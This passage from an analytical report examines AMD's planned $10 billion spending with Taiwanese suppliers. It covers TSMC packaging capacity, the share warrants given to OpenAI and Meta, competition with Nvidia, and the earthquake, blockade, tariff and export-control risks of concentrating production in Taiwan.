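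Huang's figure is what Nvidia spends each year through its existing suppliers in Taiwan. The Next Web's *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang calls Taiwan the ‘epicentre’ of the AI revolution* (2026) pointed out that it includes ordinary purchases and that Huang announced no new factories or packaging plants with it. It is unknown how much of AMD's $10 billion is ordinary purchasing.

Nvidia's accounts fit this reading. Its cost of sales was about $29 billion in the latest quarter, an annual rate of $117 billion, and its forecast for the next quarter implies an annual rate of about $148 billion. Huang's figures are therefore close to Nvidia's entire cost of sales, some of which must go to memory makers outside Taiwan.

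Cost of sales is also a fairer basis for comparing the two companies, though it includes costs outside Taiwan. AMD's was $5.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, excluding charges from past acquisitions, and Nvidia's was about $24 billion in the quarter to July. By this measure, Nvidia spends about five times as much as AMD. The ratio of Huang's $150 billion to AMD's $10 billion is not meaningful, whether it is calculated as 15 or, with AMD's sum spread over four years, as 60.

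### Who gets TSMC's packaging capacity

Packaging and memory were the main limits on AI chip production in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory that year, but only about 12% of advanced chip production. A designer that wanted to make more AI chips could get wafers more easily than packaging.

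Nvidia had reserved its packaging early, booking 800,000 to 850,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026, more than half of TSMC's output, according to a DIGITIMES report that Zuhair cites in *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that supply-chain sources in September 2026 still described Nvidia and Apple as the dominant users of TSMC's advanced wafers and packaging.

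Forecasts for AMD improved during 2026. In March, the broker KGI (2026) expected the extra CoWoS capacity in 2027 to go mainly to Nvidia, Broadcom and MediaTek. By August, Morgan Stanley expected AMD's share to rise and Nvidia's to fall because AI agents were increasing demand for processors (Yang, 2026, *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*). The estimates that Digital Citizen published show how large the shift might be. The figures for AMD's other chips and for Nvidia in 2026 are calculated from the other figures.

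| CoWoS wafers | 2026 | 2027 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD, all chips | 130,000 | 530,000 | 400,000 |
| AMD, Venice only | 50,000 | 270,000 | 220,000 |
| AMD, other chips | 80,000 | 260,000 | 180,000 |
| Nvidia | About 760,000 | 1,200,000 | About 440,000 |
| All customers | 1,400,000 | 2,700,000 | 1,300,000 |

AMD's share of CoWoS wafers would double, but Nvidia would still gain slightly more wafers than AMD. More than half of AMD's gain would go to Venice. The share going to AMD's other chips, mainly accelerators, would rise from about 6% to about 10%.

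Another research firm, Aletheia Capital, forecasts a similar increase for AMD, from 150,000 wafers to 470,000, but expects Nvidia's wafer count to grow by only about 27%. *台積電明年營收能否破8兆 不只看輝達，更要看蘇姿丰* reports these figures and discusses why TSMC might favour AMD. An unnamed analyst told its author, 劉, that TSMC had given an internal instruction to support AMD fully. AMD was the first customer for TSMC's 2-nanometre process, and it cut its orders less than any other customer in the 2022 downturn.

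Fund manager 陳慧明 was more sceptical. He told 劉 that Nvidia takes half of TSMC's CoWoS capacity and that Huang visited Taiwan at least as often as Lisa Su. AMD is TSMC's third-largest customer and accounts for about 9% of its revenue, which 陳 expects to rise to about 12% in 2027. This share gives AMD some influence, but TSMC also has to satisfy several larger or fast-growing customers.

Higher prices could also favour Nvidia. TSMC is considering raising CoWoS prices by up to 20%, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, and customers that want more wafer capacity than TSMC first allocated to them may have to pay a premium. AMD is likely to be one of them, since its original bookings were too small. Nvidia can absorb higher prices more easily because it makes an operating profit of 67 cents on each dollar of sales, compared with 34 cents for AMD's data-centre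 division.

Even customers with money have to wait for TSMC's CoWoS capacity. TSMC hopes to raise it from about 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 to 227,000 in 2027, according to industry estimates, but some equipment now takes eight months to arrive.

### Can packaging for Venice help AMD's accelerators?

The bridge projects that AMD named in May are for server processors, so they do not directly increase its output of accelerators. Other parts of the plan may do so, because the MI455X accelerator also needs a large substrate, and the server makers on AMD's list build the Helios racks that hold it.

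The bridge projects could help AMD indirectly if they keep Venice off TSMC's CoWoS lines. TrendForce cites a report that some high-end Venice models will use CoWoS-L. DIGITIMES analysts expect AMD to split Venice packaging between TSMC and outside packagers because TSMC's lines are full, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. The analysts name ASE, SPIL and the American contractor Amkor as the outside packagers, and expect Powertech to join in the second half of 2027.

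A rough calculation gives the size of the possible gain. Digital Citizen's figures of 6.75 million Venice processors and 270,000 wafers in 2027 imply 25 processors per wafer. AMD has not published the size of the MI455X module, but even a very large one, 80 millimetres square, would fit six to a wafer. So if AMD moved a million Venice processors from TSMC to ASE and SPIL,

wafers freed = 1,000,000 ÷ 25 = 40,000

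accelerators = 40,000 × 6 = 240,000.

That is about a gigawatt of Helios racks. Bridge packaging at ASE and SPIL could therefore matter a lot for accelerators, but only if TSMC let AMD keep the freed capacity instead of giving it to another customer. AMD would also need 2.9 million more stacks of high-bandwidth memory.

The published forecasts may already include this gain. DIGITIMES expects TSMC's customers to need 2.165 million CoWoS wafers in 2027, and ASE, SPIL and Amkor to process another 466,000 by similar methods. The total of 2.63 million is close to the 2.7 million in Digital Citizen's table. If that table includes work done outside TSMC, some of the 270,000 Venice wafers were already expected to be processed elsewhere.

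It is also unclear whether CoWoS packaging will limit AMD's accelerator production in 2027. The 260,000 wafers forecast for AMD's other chips would be enough for about 1.6 million MI455Xs at six per wafer, but AMD's customers planned to install roughly 3 gigawatts of its systems in 2027, or about 650,000 to 880,000 accelerators. AMD needs some of the wafers for other products and for racks due in 2028, and the forecast may be too high. If the forecast is roughly right, though, AMD is more likely to run short of memory or advanced wafers for its accelerators than of packaging.

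Advanced wafers are getting scarcer. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* forecasts that AI chips will take 86% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2027. AMD's MI455X uses that process for its base chiplets.

Helios also needs Venice processors, but three gigawatts of racks would take only about 160,000 to 220,000 of them, around 3% of the number forecast for 2027. AMD could presumably set those aside even if it were short of Venice processors overall.

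More Venice packaging would help AMD most directly in processors, where Nvidia now competes too. Digital Citizen puts 2027 shipments of Vera, Nvidia's server processor, at about 5 million. Nvidia expects its processor revenue to more than double in its next financial year, and AMD expects its server revenue to double in 2027. But DIGITIMES expects Nvidia to send some of its Vera packaging to the same contractors, so AMD would have to share their new lines.

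### The agreements with OpenAI and Meta

Two agreements help explain why AMD wants so much capacity. In 2025, OpenAI agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD accelerators, starting with 1 gigawatt in the second half of 2026, according to AMD (2025). In February 2026, AMD reached a similar agreement with Meta for up to 6 gigawatts. Business Standard's *AMD's OpenAI, Meta chip deals trigger $1 billion quarterly charge* values the Meta agreement at up to $60 billion over five years, or about $10 billion per gigawatt.

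At 218,000 to 294,000 accelerators per gigawatt, the two agreements would require 2.6 to 3.5 million accelerators. If OpenAI pays about as much per gigawatt as Meta, the agreements are worth roughly $120 billion together. Spending $10 billion to prepare suppliers looks reasonable compared with sales of that size, provided the customers buy what they agreed to.

AMD's accounts suggest that most of these sales were not yet firm in June. AMD reported only $222 million of future revenue from unfinished contracts with original terms of more than a year. That total evidently excludes the agreements with OpenAI and Meta, probably because the customers place binding orders closer to delivery. AMD's commitments to its suppliers were much firmer, and $12.9 billion of them was due after 2026.

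### How the share warrants work

To win these agreements, AMD gave each customer a warrant, which is a right to buy new shares at a fixed price. Each warrant covers up to about 10% of AMD, at one cent a share.

The shares in a customer's warrant vest in stages, as AMD's shipments reach agreed milestones and other commercial conditions are met. OpenAI's warrant also has conditions based on AMD's share price. Once shares vest, the customer can buy them from AMD for one cent each.

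AMD had 1.63 billion shares outstanding in July 2026, so each warrant covers roughly 163 million shares. If both customers earned and exercised their full warrants, AMD would have about 1.96 billion shares. A shareholder with 1% of AMD would then own 0.83%, and AMD's value would have to rise 20% for that stake to be worth as much as before.

At $400 a share, for example, 163 million shares would be worth $65 billion, more than Meta would pay for all 6 gigawatts of chips. AMD would still receive the full price in cash, but its shareholders would in effect have given Meta a discount larger than that price. If AMD's share price fell a lot, the discount would shrink.

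AMD recorded a non-cash charge of $1.07 billion for the warrants in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 66 cents a share. Without the charge, its profit of $2.43 billion would have been about $3.5 billion, before tax effects. AMD's finance chief, Jean Hu, told analysts in November that dilution would begin once OpenAI and Meta met the warrants' conditions, and that AMD expected to give more guidance on the timing in 2027.

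The warrants are useful to AMD because it gives up shares only if customers buy its chips. They also give OpenAI and Meta a reason to make those chips work well, since both profit if AMD succeeds. But they make the agreements weaker evidence that customers prefer AMD's products. The same doubt applies to AMD's deal with Anthropic, which included an agreement by AMD to invest in Anthropic.

Qualcomm has also given warrants to Amazon, Marvell to Google, and the chip start-up Cerebras to OpenAI. Nvidia instead uses its financial strength to offer guarantees that could cost it up to $118 billion, of which $105 billion supports a data-centre campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI. AMD can't match this, as it had only $8.7 billion more cash than debt at the end of the third quarter. Paying with shares may have been the only way it could offer customers anything comparable.

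### Would customers choose AMD if Nvidia had enough chips?

Customers seem to want a second supplier. Bob O'Donnell of TECHnalysis Research, quoted in a syndicated article republished by Business Standard, thought incentives had helped drive some of AMD's sales, but that pent-up demand for a serious alternative to Nvidia mattered more. He also thought AMD's products were starting to compete on performance for the price. A second supplier can protect a customer against shortages and help it bargain with Nvidia, even if the customer buys only a tenth of its chips from that supplier.

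But it is hard to separate this preference from the shortage. Nvidia sells every AI chip it can make, so a customer that turns to AMD may only be doing so because it cannot get more from Nvidia, in which case AMD gains sales without taking any from its rival. Nvidia also does not seem to be under pressure to cut prices, since it still keeps about 75% of its revenue after manufacturing costs. It expects this margin to fall to 71–72% next quarter because of higher component costs that it has not yet passed on to customers. It plans new prices for its next financial year to recover some of those costs, which may give AMD more room to compete on price.

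Software is one reason a customer might stay with Nvidia once supply improves. Many AI programs were written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving them to AMD's chips takes time and skilled engineers. AMD's own platform is ROCm. AMD told analysts in November 2025 that ROCm 7 had improved greatly in performance and in support for other software, and that customers were adopting it smoothly, according to StatementDog's *超微半導體 (AMD) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025). OpenAI and Meta can afford to write their own software for 6 gigawatts of chips. A company that wants a few racks has much less reason to do so, and AMD may therefore find it harder to win smaller customers.

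Networking was a clearer weakness for AMD before its Helios rack, which connects 72 accelerators, as many as Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72. But AMD relies on Broadcom for the switch chips, while Nvidia designs its own. Nvidia also has more experience delivering racks. Its largest cloud customers put Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time they needed for the previous generation. AMD's first customers also started their racks quickly, but AMD has not yet had to deliver racks at Nvidia's scale.

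### A few large customers that also design their own chips

AMD's growth depends on a small group of buyers, and a delay at OpenAI or Meta could greatly reduce its sales. When an analyst asked about this in November 2025, AMD replied that it was working closely with several large customers and had planned its supply chain so that they could all deploy at the same time. It has since added the agreements with Meta and Anthropic, which make it less dependent on OpenAI. But having several customers offers only limited protection, because a fall in demand for AI would affect all of them.

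Some of these customers can also design their own chips instead of buying Nvidia's. OpenAI is working on one with Broadcom, according to TrendForce. Google and Amazon already use theirs on a large scale, and TSMC recently gave Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna, more 3-nanometre capacity, Chen reported. DIGITIMES expects Broadcom and MediaTek, which help other companies design AI chips, to need 393,000 CoWoS wafers in 2027. That is more than AMD's accelerators are likely to get.

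Custom chips may be a greater danger to AMD than to Nvidia. A cloud company that designs its own accelerator already has an alternative to Nvidia and may not want the cost of supporting a third kind of chip. AMD's advantage is that its customers don't have to pay for chip design or wait years for a first product. But a company as large as Google can spread its design costs over millions of chips.

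More broadly, AMD expects the market to be big enough for everyone. It estimates that sales of AI accelerators and systems could reach $1.4 trillion a year by 2030, according to S&P Global (2026), and it plans new accelerator generations in 2027 and 2028. A 7% share of that market would be worth $98 billion, more than AMD's forecast for its entire revenue in 2027. AMD could then earn back its spending in Taiwan many times over without catching up with Nvidia.

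## The risks of relying on Taiwan and what Taiwan gains

Most of the factories AMD needs for its growth are on Taiwan's west coast, a strip about 350 kilometres long, and its $10 billion commitment will add to this concentration. 吳 reported in October that TSMC is ramping up its 2-nanometre process in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung. Powertech is also in Hsinchu, SPIL is in Taichung, Unimicron is in Taoyuan, and ASE has its main packaging plants in Kaohsiung.

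### Why the suppliers are so close together

Taiwan's government licensed chip technology from RCA, an American electronics company, in 1976 and opened a science park in Hsinchu in 1980. Morris Chang founded TSMC there in 1987 to make chips that other companies had designed. Independent contractors grew up around TSMC to package and test its customers' wafers. Server makers such as Inventec and Wistron, which was once part of Acer, built laptops for foreign brands before they built servers.

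Being close together saves these companies money mainly during development, when a new package fails and engineers from several companies have to find out why. It saves little on freight, because chips are light and valuable. High-bandwidth memory, for example, already arrives by air from South Korea.

Suppose each trial of a new package needs three shipments between the foundry, the packager and a test laboratory. Each takes one day by road within Taiwan, or four days by air with customs checks. If the companies need twelve trials, one after another, they save

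12 × 3 × (4 − 1) = 108 days.

These figures are invented, but a delay of that size would be serious for AMD, which took only about six months to bring Venice from production ramp to general sale. Engineers can also travel the length of the coast by high-speed train in about two hours. Distance matters less once a product is in steady production, because parts can be shipped continuously. New packaging methods like EFB therefore benefit most from staying near TSMC.

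### Earthquakes, drought, power cuts and blockade

Taiwan's chip industry has been through many disruptions, most of them short.

| Date | Event | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| September 1999 | Magnitude 7.6 earthquake | More than 2,400 deaths; power cuts stopped Hsinchu's chip factories for days |
| Spring 2021 | Worst drought in 56 years | Water cuts of up to 15% for large industrial users in some areas; TSMC brought in water by lorry |
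| March 2022 | Fault at a power station in Kaohsiung | About 5.5 million households lost power |
| August 2022 | Chinese military exercises around Taiwan | Ships and aircraft changed route for several days |
| April 2024 | Magnitude 7.2 earthquake | TSMC lost about NT$3 billion after insurance |
| January 2025 | Magnitude 6.4 earthquake | TSMC lost about NT$5.3 billion after insurance |
| December 2025 | Chinese exercises that rehearsed a blockade of ports | Flight disruption for more than 100,000 passengers |

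The 2024 and 2025 earthquakes did little lasting damage to TSMC. The company had more than 70% of its machines running again within ten hours of the 2024 earthquake, and its loss from the January 2025 earthquake was about 0.6% of that quarter's revenue. The 2025 earthquake was weaker but cost TSMC more because it struck close to the company's plants in Tainan. An advanced wafer takes three months or more to make, so customers may not notice the missing chips until weeks after a factory has restarted.

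In its August quarterly report, AMD lists power cuts, water shortages and extreme heat among the risks at its manufacturers. It also mentions losing inventory in a 2024 incident at a contract manufacturer. AMD put the loss at $65 million at the time but did not name the site.

A blockade would be much worse, because it could stop every plant at once and last for months. Taiwan imports more than 95% of its energy. It generates nearly half its electricity from natural gas and stores only about 11 days' supply of gas, so even undamaged factories could lose power.

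AMD could not keep selling for long. Its finished goods cost $2.26 billion at the end of June, and its cost of sales, excluding acquisition charges, was $5.07 billion for the quarter. That gives

2.26 ÷ 5.07 × 91 days ≈ 41 days of sales.

AMD also had $5.3 billion of unfinished goods, but many would have been in Taiwan or needed more work there. Customers and distributors hold some stock of their own, which would give them a little more time.

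### Packaging in China and Malaysia

AMD's packaging is less concentrated in Taiwan than its wafer supply. Two joint ventures with affiliates of Tongfu Microelectronics do most of AMD's assembly and testing in Suzhou, China, and Penang, Malaysia. AMD owned both plants outright until 2016, when it sold 85% of them to Tongfu.

These plants do little to protect AMD from a crisis in Taiwan, because they still need TSMC's wafers. AMD's purchases from its part-owned affiliates in the first half of 2026, mostly for packaging and testing, were only about an eighth of its cost of sales. The plants also have no announced role in packaging the MI455X or Venice.

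In a conflict over Taiwan, AMD could lose access to the Suzhou packaging plant in China at the same time as it lost TSMC's wafers. The Penang plant would be safer, but without those wafers it would have few advanced chips to package.

### Venice in Arizona and the agreement with Amkor

AMD also plans to make Venice at TSMC's site in Arizona to diversify its production, according to Focus Taiwan. In April 2025, AMD said it had validated its older Turin chips made at that site. It has not published a date or volume for Venice production there.

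TSMC's plans for Arizona have grown from $12 billion in 2020 to $265 billion. TSMC lists six wafer factories, two advanced packaging plants and a research centre, and in July 2026 it added plans for four more wafer factories. Chairman C.C. Wei declined to give a firm timetable when asked whether TSMC would spend the latest $100 billion over three years or five. He said the pace depended mostly on the market and customers' demand, Focus Taiwan reported.

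Chips made in Arizona currently have to go back to Asia for advanced packaging. TSMC and Amkor, the largest American packaging contractor, began to address this in October 2024 with a memorandum covering a plant that Amkor planned in Peoria, Arizona (TSMC, 2024). In June 2026 they signed a ten-year agreement under which TSMC will buy advanced packaging and testing from Amkor. Amkor gave no volumes or prices in its announcement, and warned in the legal notice that the Arizona campus might be late or never be built (Amkor, 2026). Such warnings are routine, but even Amkor's own target, set in 2025, was to start production in early 2028.

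### Could anyone build a Helios rack without Taiwan?

The table shows where each main step could happen. The 2028 column assumes that current projects stay on schedule and that AMD can get a share of their output.

| Step | Without Taiwan today? | By 2028? |
|---|---|---|
| 2-nanometre compute chiplets for the MI455X and Venice | No | Small volumes at best, in Arizona |
| 3-nanometre chiplets for the MI455X | No | Yes, in Arizona |
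| 6-nanometre input-output chiplets for Venice | No | Probably only after a redesign for another process |
| Hybrid bonding for the MI455X | No | Uncertain; depends on TSMC's packaging plants in Arizona |
| 2.5D packaging | Possibly for Venice, at Amkor in South Korea | Possibly for both chips, in Arizona |
| High-bandwidth memory | Yes, from Samsung in South Korea | Yes |
| Substrates | Partly, from Japan, Malaysia and Austria | Partly |
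| Rack assembly | Yes, in the United States and elsewhere | Yes |

A rack needs every one of these steps, so nobody can build Helios without Taiwan today. Rack assembly is the easiest step to move. Sanmina bought American factories from AMD, while Wistron, Wiwynn and Inventec have announced plants in Texas. Racks assembled in the US would still contain chips from Taiwan, including Broadcom's switch chips, which TSMC also makes.

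The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) depends partly on Taiwan, because SK Hynix buys the base chips for its HBM4 stacks from TSMC, while Samsung makes its own. SK Hynix broke ground in August on an HBM packaging plant in Indiana that will cost more than $4 billion, iNews24 reported. The plant will bring more HBM packaging to the United States, but not the manufacture of the base chips.

By 2028, the 2-nanometre chiplets are likely to be the main obstacle. TSMC has moved up production of 3-nanometre chips at its second Arizona factory to the third quarter of 2027. The third factory could contribute from 2028 at the earliest, according to a UDN analysis. AMD would have to share that factory's first wafers with other large customers, and chiplets finished late in 2028 would not reach a working rack until 2029.

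Most new capacity will still be in Taiwan. On TSMC's October earnings call, Wei described plans for 13 new wafer and packaging plants there over the next few years, compared with five or six abroad.

### Tariffs and Washington's pressure to move production

The US government wants more of this work done in the United States. The American share of world wafer production fell from 37% in 1990 to less than 10% in 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership Through an Agreement on Trade & Investment*. The government is using tariffs and tariff exemptions to reverse the decline.

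In January 2026, President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips under Section 232, a law that allows tariffs on national security grounds. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) names AMD's MI325X accelerator as an example. But chips for American data centres are exempt, so the tariff has hardly affected AMD's main customers. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that the exemption let processing units worth $143.2 billion enter the United States largely untaxed in the first half of 2026.

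The exemption may not last. A government review that could end it was due on 1 July but had not appeared by late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). Stan cites a technology trade association's estimate that ending the exemption would cost the American economy $90 billion a year. The association represents companies that would pay the tariff, so the estimate may be high.

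The cost of tariffs to AMD's customers could be large. If a gigawatt of AMD systems costs about $10 billion, as the reported value of the Meta agreement implies, a 25% tariff on the full amount would add $2.5 billion, and a 15% tariff would add $1.5 billion. The actual cost would depend on the declared value of the imports and on which parts the tariff covered.

Taiwan negotiated better trade terms with the United States in a January 2026 agreement. Taiwanese companies are to invest at least $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan will provide credit guarantees for at least another $250 billion. Most Taiwanese goods face a tariff of no more than 15%. A company building new chip capacity in the United States can import up to 2.5 times that capacity free of Section 232 duties during construction, and up to 1.5 times afterward.

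If TSMC built a factory in Arizona for 20,000 wafers a month, it could import chips from 50,000 wafers a month without duty during construction. Afterwards the quota would fall to 30,000, so TSMC would have to keep building to keep the larger quota. AMD would benefit only if TSMC used part of the quota for AMD's chips, and the published terms contain no rule for dividing it among customers.

Above the quota, Taiwan expects to pay no more than 15%, according to UDN's *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款*. Economy minister Kung Ming-hsin told legislators in December that he was also trying to extend the exemption to equipment and materials suppliers, UDN reported. Taiwan's first round of financing under the agreement is $800 million, about 0.3% of the promised guarantees, and the government says it will open a second only if companies need it.

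The United States could still impose wider chip tariffs. In September, commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said companies that make chips in the country would pay no tariffs and others should expect them, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). The government had not announced these tariffs by late November, The Straits Times reported. The government had also proposed separate tariffs on goods from 14 economies, including Taiwan, but exempted chips and servers, so AMD would not be affected, Mint reported. It has until 11 March 2027 to decide on that proposal.

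NIST, a US government agency, attributes TSMC's extra $100 billion for its Arizona expansion to the January trade agreement, while TSMC's Wei emphasised demand from American customers. Both probably contributed, since the agreement rewards new American capacity and TSMC can sell nearly everything it makes.

### Export controls

Export controls have cost AMD more than the earthquakes did. After the US government required licences to export the MI308 accelerator to China in April 2025, AMD took about $440 million in inventory and related charges that year. It later received some licences. In February 2026, the government also licensed exports of the MI325 to certain Chinese customers, but these chips must pass through the United States for inspection and are subject to the 25% tariff there.

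Taiwan plans to tighten its own export rules by adding advanced chips and AI servers to its list of controlled goods, which would make unauthorised shipments to China a crime, according to Asianet Newsable's *Amid TSMC-Terafab Talks, Taiwan Said To Be Mulling Greater Curbs*. In November, TSMC began suspending some advanced orders from Chinese customers because of new American rules, Al Bayan reported, citing Reuters. TSMC also increased its checks on customers' owners, packaging companies and shipping routes. AMD's products for American customers should be largely unaffected, but server makers in Taiwan will need to keep closer track of where their machines go.

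### Does AMD's money make the dependence worse?

The argument against AMD's plan is that it will keep production in Taiwan for longer. AMD's suppliers will need orders for their new lines for years, and AMD can't quickly move a package's production to another country. Packaging plants are quicker to build than wafer factories, so AMD could have used some of the money to prepare packaging in Arizona for the Venice chips it plans to make there. The White House has warned that a disruption to chip imports could strain American industry and the military, and placing more orders in Taiwan increases US exposure to such a disruption.

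The case for relying on Taiwan is that no other place can supply enough capacity in time. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and reached volume production there at the end of 2024. At the same pace, a wafer factory announced in May 2026 would reach volume production in late 2030, but AMD wants the capacity it is financing for sales from late 2026 through 2029. Production outside Taiwan also costs more, and 吳 reported that overseas plants were lowering TSMC's profit margins. When reporters asked Lisa Su in October whether AMD would take part in a possible TSMC plant in Texas, she did not answer directly, according to cash.ch (2026).

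Moving only the packaging abroad could even make AMD's supply less reliable. Suppose that each year there is a 3% chance of a long shutdown in Taiwan and a separate 3% chance of one in another country. If all the work is in Taiwan, AMD has a 3% chance of losing production. If the wafers come from Taiwan and the packaging is abroad, either shutdown is enough to stop AMD:

1 − 0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 5.9%.

AMD gains protection only if each place can do every step on its own. The chance of losing everything then falls to 0.03 × 0.03, or about 0.1%, although a shutdown in one place would still reduce output. The probabilities are invented, but the reasoning holds whenever the shutdowns are independent.

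For the next two years, packaging more chips in Taiwan adds little to AMD's existing dependence on the island, because AMD can't package 2-nanometre chips until TSMC has made them there. The concern about relying on Taiwan carries more weight from about 2028, when Arizona should be producing advanced wafers and a lack of packaging there could become the reason they still have to be shipped across the Pacific.

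### Orders, factories and jobs in Taiwan

Taiwan's economy ministry expects economic growth of more than 12% in 2026, and exports reached $758.3 billion in the first ten months, up 47.7% from a year earlier, according to UDN's *美232半導體關稅？* (2026). Chips, computers and related products make up more than 70% of Taiwan's exports to the United States.

Spread over four years, AMD's $10 billion would equal less than 0.3% of Taiwan's exports at their current pace. It could still matter a lot to individual suppliers, especially Powertech, whose panel business has only a few large customers. New lines will also need technicians and engineers, but AMD has not said how many jobs they will create. Because ASE, Unimicron and others were already expanding, it would be hard to separate the jobs AMD creates from those that would have existed anyway.

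Taiwanese officials are trying to keep this growth at home while helping companies invest in the United States. The economy ministry points to Taiwan's rising share of the American market and its place as the third-largest source of US imports. The balance is politically sensitive because many Taiwanese believe the world's need for their chips helps deter a Chinese attack. Former president Tsai Ing-wen called the industry a "silicon shield" in 2021. AMD's investment supports that idea by giving another large American company a reason to care about Taiwan's security. But nobody can be sure that this deterrent works, and it protects AMD only if China considers the economic cost of an attack too high.

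The boom also leaves Taiwan exposed to a fall in AI spending. If exports dropped back to their 2025 level, Taiwan would lose about $245 billion of sales over ten months, far more than AMD's purchases could replace. Customers' prepayments would reduce Unimicron's losses, but if AMD and Broadcom cut their orders, Powertech would be left with a factory full of panel equipment that few other customers are ready to use.
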